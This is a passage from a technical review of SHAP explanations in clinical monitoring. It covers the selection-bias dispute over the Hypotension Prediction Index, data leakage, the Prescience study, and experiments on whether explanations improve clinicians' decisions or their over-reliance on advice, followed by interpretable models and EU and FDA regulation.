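Any selected reading with a MAP of 75 mmHg or less therefore had to come before hypotension. But in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) found that only 18% of real patients' readings of 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes. The 2018 rules excluded the other 82%, because a reading of 72 could not count as a non-event.

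Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated the effect of this selection on current MAP as a predictor, and its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.93. They also speculated that the selection had made the index rely almost entirely on MAP during training. In the selected data, MAP alone predicted the outcome perfectly below 75 mmHg, so any other feature could only make the prediction worse. If they are right, the index should be little more than current MAP on a different scale.

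The bias also affected the evidence that the index worked. At least three of the eight later validation studies used the same selection. One study that avoided it found an AUROC of 0.768, though from only 77 hypotensive events. The development paper compared the index with the recent change in MAP, not with MAP itself, and only one of the eight later studies compared it with current MAP.

### The developers' reply

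Davies and colleagues, several of whom work for Edwards, reanalysed more than four million readings from 2,022 patients. They repeated the original selection and then ran a forward analysis, which starts from each reading and checks whether hypotension follows. For patients with arterial catheters, the index's AUROC at five minutes was 0.957 with the original selection and 0.923 in the forward analysis. They concluded that the index still predicts hypotension accurately, but current MAP had an AUROC of 0.932 in the forward analysis.

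They reject the claim that the index learned to treat every MAP below 75 as a sign of coming hypotension. They report that the index can be anything from 7 to 98 at a MAP of 75. This shows that MAP doesn't completely determine the index, but 75 is the edge of the disputed range, and the extremes of millions of readings are poor evidence of typical values. A logistic regression would also smooth a sharp cut-off, so biased training could also produce a spread of values there.

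They also object that MAP predicts future MAP well for the trivial reason that pressure has to pass through 70 on its way from 80 to 60. Heart rate predicts its own future values just as well. This explains why the simple rule works, but it doesn't make the rule less useful, and a commercial index still has to do better than the rule. They warn that treating every patient whose MAP reaches 72 would mean treating many who didn't need it. That is a fair objection to using 72 as an automatic trigger for drugs, but it favours the index only if the index gives fewer false alarms.

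Their best evidence that the index improves on mean arterial pressure is a reclassification analysis, in which it did 7.6% better when missed episodes and false alarms counted equally. That result depends on the thresholds chosen, and the index showed no advantage in AUROC.

The dispute continued in two opposing papers. Longrois and de Tymowski (2024), in *PRO*, defend the index's clinical relevance on physiological grounds. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *CON*, argue that its makers should validate it again or rebuild it. They also discuss an erratum that retracted the main conclusion of one validation study.

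### A simple pressure alarm

*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with mean arterial pressure (MAP) in 100 patients having surgery. An alarm at a MAP of 73 mmHg agreed with the index's standard alarm (a score above 85) 97% of the time. Two alarms that are usually silent will often agree anyway, but the other results also show little difference between the index and MAP. For hypotension within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index, 0.88 for current MAP, and only 0.66 for the recent change in MAP, the comparison used in 2018. Hypotension followed 31.9% of the index's alarms and 32.9% of alarms at a MAP of 72 mmHg.

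Michard, Mulder and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and MAP in these patients. Davies and colleagues had found a seemingly much weaker relationship, with MAP explaining 77% of the variation in the index. The two figures come from different patients and may also measure different things. The relationship is curved, so a straight-line fit can miss much of it even when the index almost always rises as MAP falls.

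The index did seem to have an advantage in Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues' *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2025). In 91 patients whose clinicians couldn't see the index, they tested both its instant alarm and its pop-up warning, which appears only after the score has stayed at 85 or more for 40 seconds:

| Alert | Alerts followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
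|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 72 | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

The pop-up gave far fewer false warnings than an ordinary MAP alarm. But most of the difference disappeared when Rellum and colleagues gave the MAP alarm the same 40-second delay, and the two then warned equally early. The delay seems to matter much more than the other information in the pressure wave. Rellum and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that the delayed MAP alarm works as well in practice. In *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, Mulder, Florax and colleagues describe a blinded randomised trial of a MAP alarm against the index.

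### Whether treating the low reading helps

Trials of the index also test whether raising low blood pressure makes patients safer. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021), 99 patients received either standard care or treatment triggered by an index of 85 or more. The time-weighted average depth of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. Patients in the index group also spent more time hypertensive and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

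Acting on the index therefore changed the pressure, but according to Michard and colleagues, a trial with more than 900 patients found no reduction in kidney injury, other complications, length of stay or deaths. Low pressure during surgery is associated with all these complications, so it can be a useful warning sign even if correcting it doesn't prevent them. A large SHAP value for low pressure is thus not, by itself, a reason to treat it. However, the trial compared whole treatment strategies, so it doesn't show that leaving severe hypotension untreated is safe.

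### What SHAP could have revealed

If MAP had been one of the index's inputs, a SHAP ranking could have shown that it dominated the predictions. Michard and colleagues cite a systematic review of 21 other machine-learning studies of hypotension, in which MAP was often the most important predictor. A developer who sees such a ranking should ask whether the other features improve prediction beyond MAP alone.

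According to Davies and colleagues, none of the index's 23 features is MAP, systolic pressure or diastolic pressure. All are mathematical combinations, and their typical influences are similar, so none dominates. They offer this as evidence that the index doesn't simply mirror MAP, but the evidence is weak.

Suppose 23 features contribute equally to a score, and half of the variation in each contribution follows MAP while the other half is independent noise. Each feature gets about 4% of the total SHAP importance. In the sum, the parts that follow MAP reinforce each other and the noise mostly cancels, so MAP accounts for 96% of the variation in the score.

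If an analyst added mean arterial pressure (MAP) as a twenty-fourth column, marginal SHAP still would not show whether the score tracks it, though conditional SHAP would give MAP some credit. Grouping the features by signal wouldn't help either, because all 23 come from the same pressure wave. The quickest check is to plot the score against MAP.

No version of SHAP could have shown that the training cases were biased, because SHAP uses the model and the background data but not what happened to the patients afterwards. It could explain why the model gave a high risk at a MAP of 72, but not show that hypotension follows only 18% of such readings. A ranking with MAP at the top would also have looked medically sensible, since blood pressure passes through low values before reaching lower ones.

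A tree ensemble trained on the same cases would probably have split at a MAP of 75, producing a sudden jump there in a dependence plot. Someone who knew the selection rule might recognise the number. But finding the bias itself requires comparing predictions with outcomes in unselected patients, or reading the methods section as carefully as Enevoldsen and Vistisen did.

### Leaks in columns and leaks in rows

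Michard and colleagues describe the index's problem as data leakage, because its developers used the outcome to choose the input data. Data leakage gives a model information during training or testing that it won't have in use. SHAP is most likely to expose leakage when the leaked information is in a column with a suspicious name.

In González's study of tumour fragments, the gene column's high SHAP score prompted a shuffling test that revealed memorisation. An antibiotic order could also stand out with a high SHAP score.

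A leak is harder to spot when the column's name gives no hint of it. Suppose a hospital's software smooths stored blood pressures by averaging each reading with those from the next five minutes. The "current" pressure would then include part of the fall that the model is supposed to predict. SHAP would rank it first, as a doctor would expect. The monitor would be less accurate once installed, because the later readings needed for the average wouldn't be available yet.

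Leaks can also come from how developers choose or divide the rows, rather than from any column. Zhou and colleagues' fatigue model produced smooth, plausible SHAP curves, although the training data probably contained near-copies of its test rows. *Dynamic machine-learning model for early prediction of intraoperative hypotension* avoids this problem by keeping each case's rows together when dividing the data. Closely repeated readings can also make test results misleading. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* warns that one alarm lasting through many readings can count as many correct predictions.

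Recording errors can go unnoticed in the same way. In the driving study by Puspasari and colleagues, the two columns that contradicted each other ranked highest, where one might expect them in a fatigue detector.

A developer can check the rows for data leakage by running the finished model on every consecutive reading from new patients, counting each episode once, and comparing the model's performance with that of the simplest available rule. For the Hypotension Prediction Index, that rule was an alarm set at a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg.

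## What SHAP displays do for clinicians and operators

An explanation can be accurate and stable and still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare people who see only a prediction with people who see the same prediction and its explanation. In many studies, they instead compare users who have the classifier's help with users who don't, or ask users whether they liked the explanation.

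### Prescience

The best-known test of a SHAP display in monitoring is the study of Prescience, which Lundberg, Nair and colleagues describe in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. They built Prescience from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. During an operation, a gradient-boosting model with 1,242 trees and 3,905 features estimates the risk that oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes.

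Prescience treats all the features computed from one signal as a single player in the Shapley calculation, so the anaesthetist sees one contribution for each signal, such as breath volume. It shows each contribution as a multiplier of the odds, which is equivalent to adding SHAP values in log-odds. In one example, a normal pulse multiplies the typical odds by 0.75, a low breath volume by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2, which makes the odds 2.4 times the typical odds.

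Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk at 523 moments. Each had Prescience's help for about half of them and never saw the same moment both with and without it. They also estimated, for 198 procedures, the risk of low oxygen at any time during the operation, using only what was known before it began. The AUROCs were:

| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
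|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation, made beforehand | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience improved the anaesthetists' predictions, but they saw the risk and its explanation together, so we can't tell from the study which of the two helped. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the displayed risk would have scored 0.81 on the five-minute task, which is higher than the average for anaesthetists using Prescience. Lundberg and colleagues also note that when anaesthetists departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The risk alone could therefore account for the whole gain. A third condition, showing the risk without the explanation, would have separated the two effects.

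The test moments were chosen more fairly than in the original study of the Hypotension Prediction Index. Saturation had been at least 95% for ten minutes before every test moment, whether or not a fall followed, so the selection rule didn't make a low current reading a sure sign of a coming fall. But about a third of the moments preceded a fall, far more than in ordinary surgery, and the test excluded cases where saturation dipped only slightly. The estimate that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States assumes that the result would hold in live operations.

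Lundberg and colleagues also checked the explanations by perturbing the inputs. They replaced one signal's features with values from other cases, averaged the model's outputs, and compared the change from the original output with the signal's SHAP value. The two agreed closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92) and for the oxygen fraction in the supplied gas (R² = 0.81). Some agreement was likely, because this change is the signal's contribution when it becomes known last, and SHAP includes that contribution in its average. The check supports the calculation for two signals, but doesn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

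In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients' disease would be controlled. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65 when they saw a logistic regression's prediction and its SHAP explanation together. Like the Prescience experiment, the study did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

### Adding only the explanation

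*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of an AI recommendation from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases without help, some with other doctors' doses, some with a dose suggested by an AI system, and some with the AI's dose and a simple ranking of the features behind it. The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the ranking and 85 with it. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the ranking.

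The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not how good their dosing decisions were, because nobody knows the best dose for such patients. The feature ranking made the advice no more persuasive. Some doctors said the listed features seemed physiologically implausible, which may be one reason.

Insulin doses are easier to score. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians choose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI system's suggested dose, and finally with both the suggested dose and an explanation based on a variant of the Shapley value that includes interactions. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a similar three-step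 comparison in which 35 neurosurgeons were given heatmaps as explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also showed participants the prediction before the explanation, and recorded their confidence at each step.

| Measure | Alone | With the prediction | With the prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in insulin dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
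| Confidence in insulin dose (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |
| Neurosurgeons' accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Confidence in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

For insulin, the explanation reduced the error by about as much as the suggested dose had, but neither reduction was statistically significant on its own. With eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The clinicians also saw the same cases more than once, at least a week apart, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Among the neurosurgeons, the explanation added less than one percentage point, and 31% of the decisions they changed because of it became worse. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, the explanation raised confidence but not accuracy.

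A clinician who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to look for contrary evidence or ask a colleague, so satisfaction surveys are weak evidence that a safety display helps. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, for example, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in the model's predictions, but the survey did not test their decisions. In the sepsis experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

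*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result with physiological signals. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. When they used AI to check their finished work, their median performance at finding individual events was about 30% better with a transparent version than with an unexplained one. The transparent version used DeepLift, an attribution method for neural networks, not SHAP. Performance was also measured against the same clinical standard used to train the AI, which favoured people who agreed with the AI.

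The professionals took longer with the transparent version and with the later check. The extra time may be acceptable for a sleep recording, but an anaesthetist whose monitor warns one minute ahead can't postpone the decision for a second review. A drowsy driver shouldn't study a chart, so an explanation of a drowsiness warning is more useful to the engineers who investigate it afterwards.

### When the advice is wrong

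Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected. Explanations might prevent it by showing that the advice rests on a bad reason, or encourage it by making bad advice look well founded.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to dangerous advice in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors treated six patients with sepsis and saw doses suggested by a supposed AI system. Two of the suggestions were dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe suggestions, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

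This is reassuring about extreme errors, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped, because every suggestion came with four of them, including a list of the five most important features. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when a suggestion was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, against 704 for safe ones), but almost all of the extra fixations were on the suggested dose itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference.

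The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the suggested dose was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't have revealed which suggestions were dangerous. The experiment shows that doctors can reject extreme doses without help from an explanation, but it doesn't fairly test whether a good explanation would help them catch a subtler error.

In a study by He and colleagues, the AI system's insulin dose was left unchanged, but in ten cases its explanation was made false by shuffling the contributions among the features. The clinicians were not told. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for junior doctors. The clinicians were evidently reading the explanations, so a faulty SHAP program could do harm even when the prediction is sound.

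Other experiments provide little evidence that explanations protect people from bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference easily explained by chance. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs in which explanations also failed to protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations. Experience may matter more than explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations written by language models increased over-reliance among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

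### The case for showing attributions

Clinicians may ignore even an accurate warning if it comes without a reason, and the way the reason is presented affects whether they accept it. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, cite a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribed blood products before operations. Explanations in a form suited to clinicians scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP plots. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method among medical students and the general public, and found that format often mattered more than content and that text was popular.

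Higher acceptance is an advantage only if the advice is good. A fluent paragraph can make a doubtful attribution more convincing without making it more accurate. He and colleagues built medical rules into how the explanation is calculated so that, for instance, rising blood glucose would not appear as a reason for less insulin. Specialists judged 74.3% of the explanation's items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But if the model does respond to rising glucose by lowering the dose, the rule hides a fault that the clinician needs to know about.

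Attributions could also help clinicians recognise errors. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a model trained on real operations learns what happens when anaesthetists intervene as usual, so a patient can have a low predicted risk only because anaesthetists normally treat such patients. They hope an explanation will let the anaesthetist notice when the estimate depends on the treatment. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

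The third argument is that an explanation can suggest what to do. In one replayed operation, the risk predicted by Prescience rose sharply because the volume of each breath had dropped, and oxygen saturation later fell. An anaesthetist who saw that reason could check the ventilation first, whereas the risk alone would not suggest where to look. For this use, the SHAP value only has to point to something the anaesthetist can examine.

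SHAP values don't measure the benefit of treatment. Lundberg and colleagues attribute 20% of Prescience's risk prediction to drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control, and infer that many of the predicted episodes may be preventable. But that share describes how the model predicts risk, not what would happen if the anaesthetist changed those drugs or settings. For example, the predicted risk rose at high levels of supplied oxygen, which they suspect reflects the condition of the patients who received it.

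Most of the cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview, but several wanted counterfactuals, or what-if examples, for uncertain cases. One suggested showing SHAP by default and letting users click to see the counterfactuals.

### Validation and readable models

Clinicians already rely on instruments that give no explanation for their readings. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, give pulse oximeters as an example, and note that doctors adopted general anaesthetics long before anyone understood how they worked. Good evidence of benefit was enough. Their review found no prospective trial comparing the effects of AI with and without explanations on perioperative outcomes. For a hospital choosing a monitor, a trial showing that its alarms help patients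 would be much better evidence than an attractive SHAP display.

Explanations also can't replace such trials, as the previous section's account of the Hypotension Prediction Index showed. But validation measures only average performance. A nurse can't use it to determine whether a particular alarm comes from a loose sensor, so a validated monitor may still need to display its inputs and signal quality.

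Another option is a model that people can read directly. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites the argument of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that high-stakes medical decisions call for interpretable models, not explanations added to opaque ones. Logistic regression is one such model, and an additive model is a more flexible one:

log-odds = β₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

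Each g is a curve showing how one reading changes the log-odds. The curve for heart rate could be high at both ends and low in the middle, which a single coefficient can't represent. A SHAP bar reflects only one point on the curve, while the whole curve also shows how the log-odds would change if the reading changed.

Additive models leave out interactions unless the developer adds them, retraining can still move credit between correlated readings, and nobody will study 184 curves during an operation. People can also over-rely on models they understand. Still, a doctor or engineer can inspect the whole model before anyone uses it, without a separate program whose settings change the answer.

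How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the task. For Prescience's predictions before surgery, with about 42,000 training procedures, boosting was only slightly better than a lasso logistic regression. For its predictions during surgery, with eight million training moments, boosting was clearly better. Wang and colleagues cite several anaesthesia studies in which lasso regression approached or matched more complex models. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* accepts adding explanations to an opaque model if developers test their stability and validate them clinically, but recommends keeping a readable model as a benchmark. That is a sensible minimum, because without the benchmark nobody can tell how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

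### What regulators ask for

According to Wang and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act classes AI for medical decision support as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Neither article prescribes SHAP or any other attribution method. A bar chart that users misread as treatment advice would meet both requirements poorly.

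The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the Hypotension Prediction Index, which Wang and colleagues describe as opaque, so clearance evidently doesn't require publishing the formula.

Adding a SHAP display to a monitor that analyses a patient's continuous sensor signals wouldn't exempt it from regulation as a medical device in the US. US law exempts some decision-support software, on conditions that include health professionals being able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
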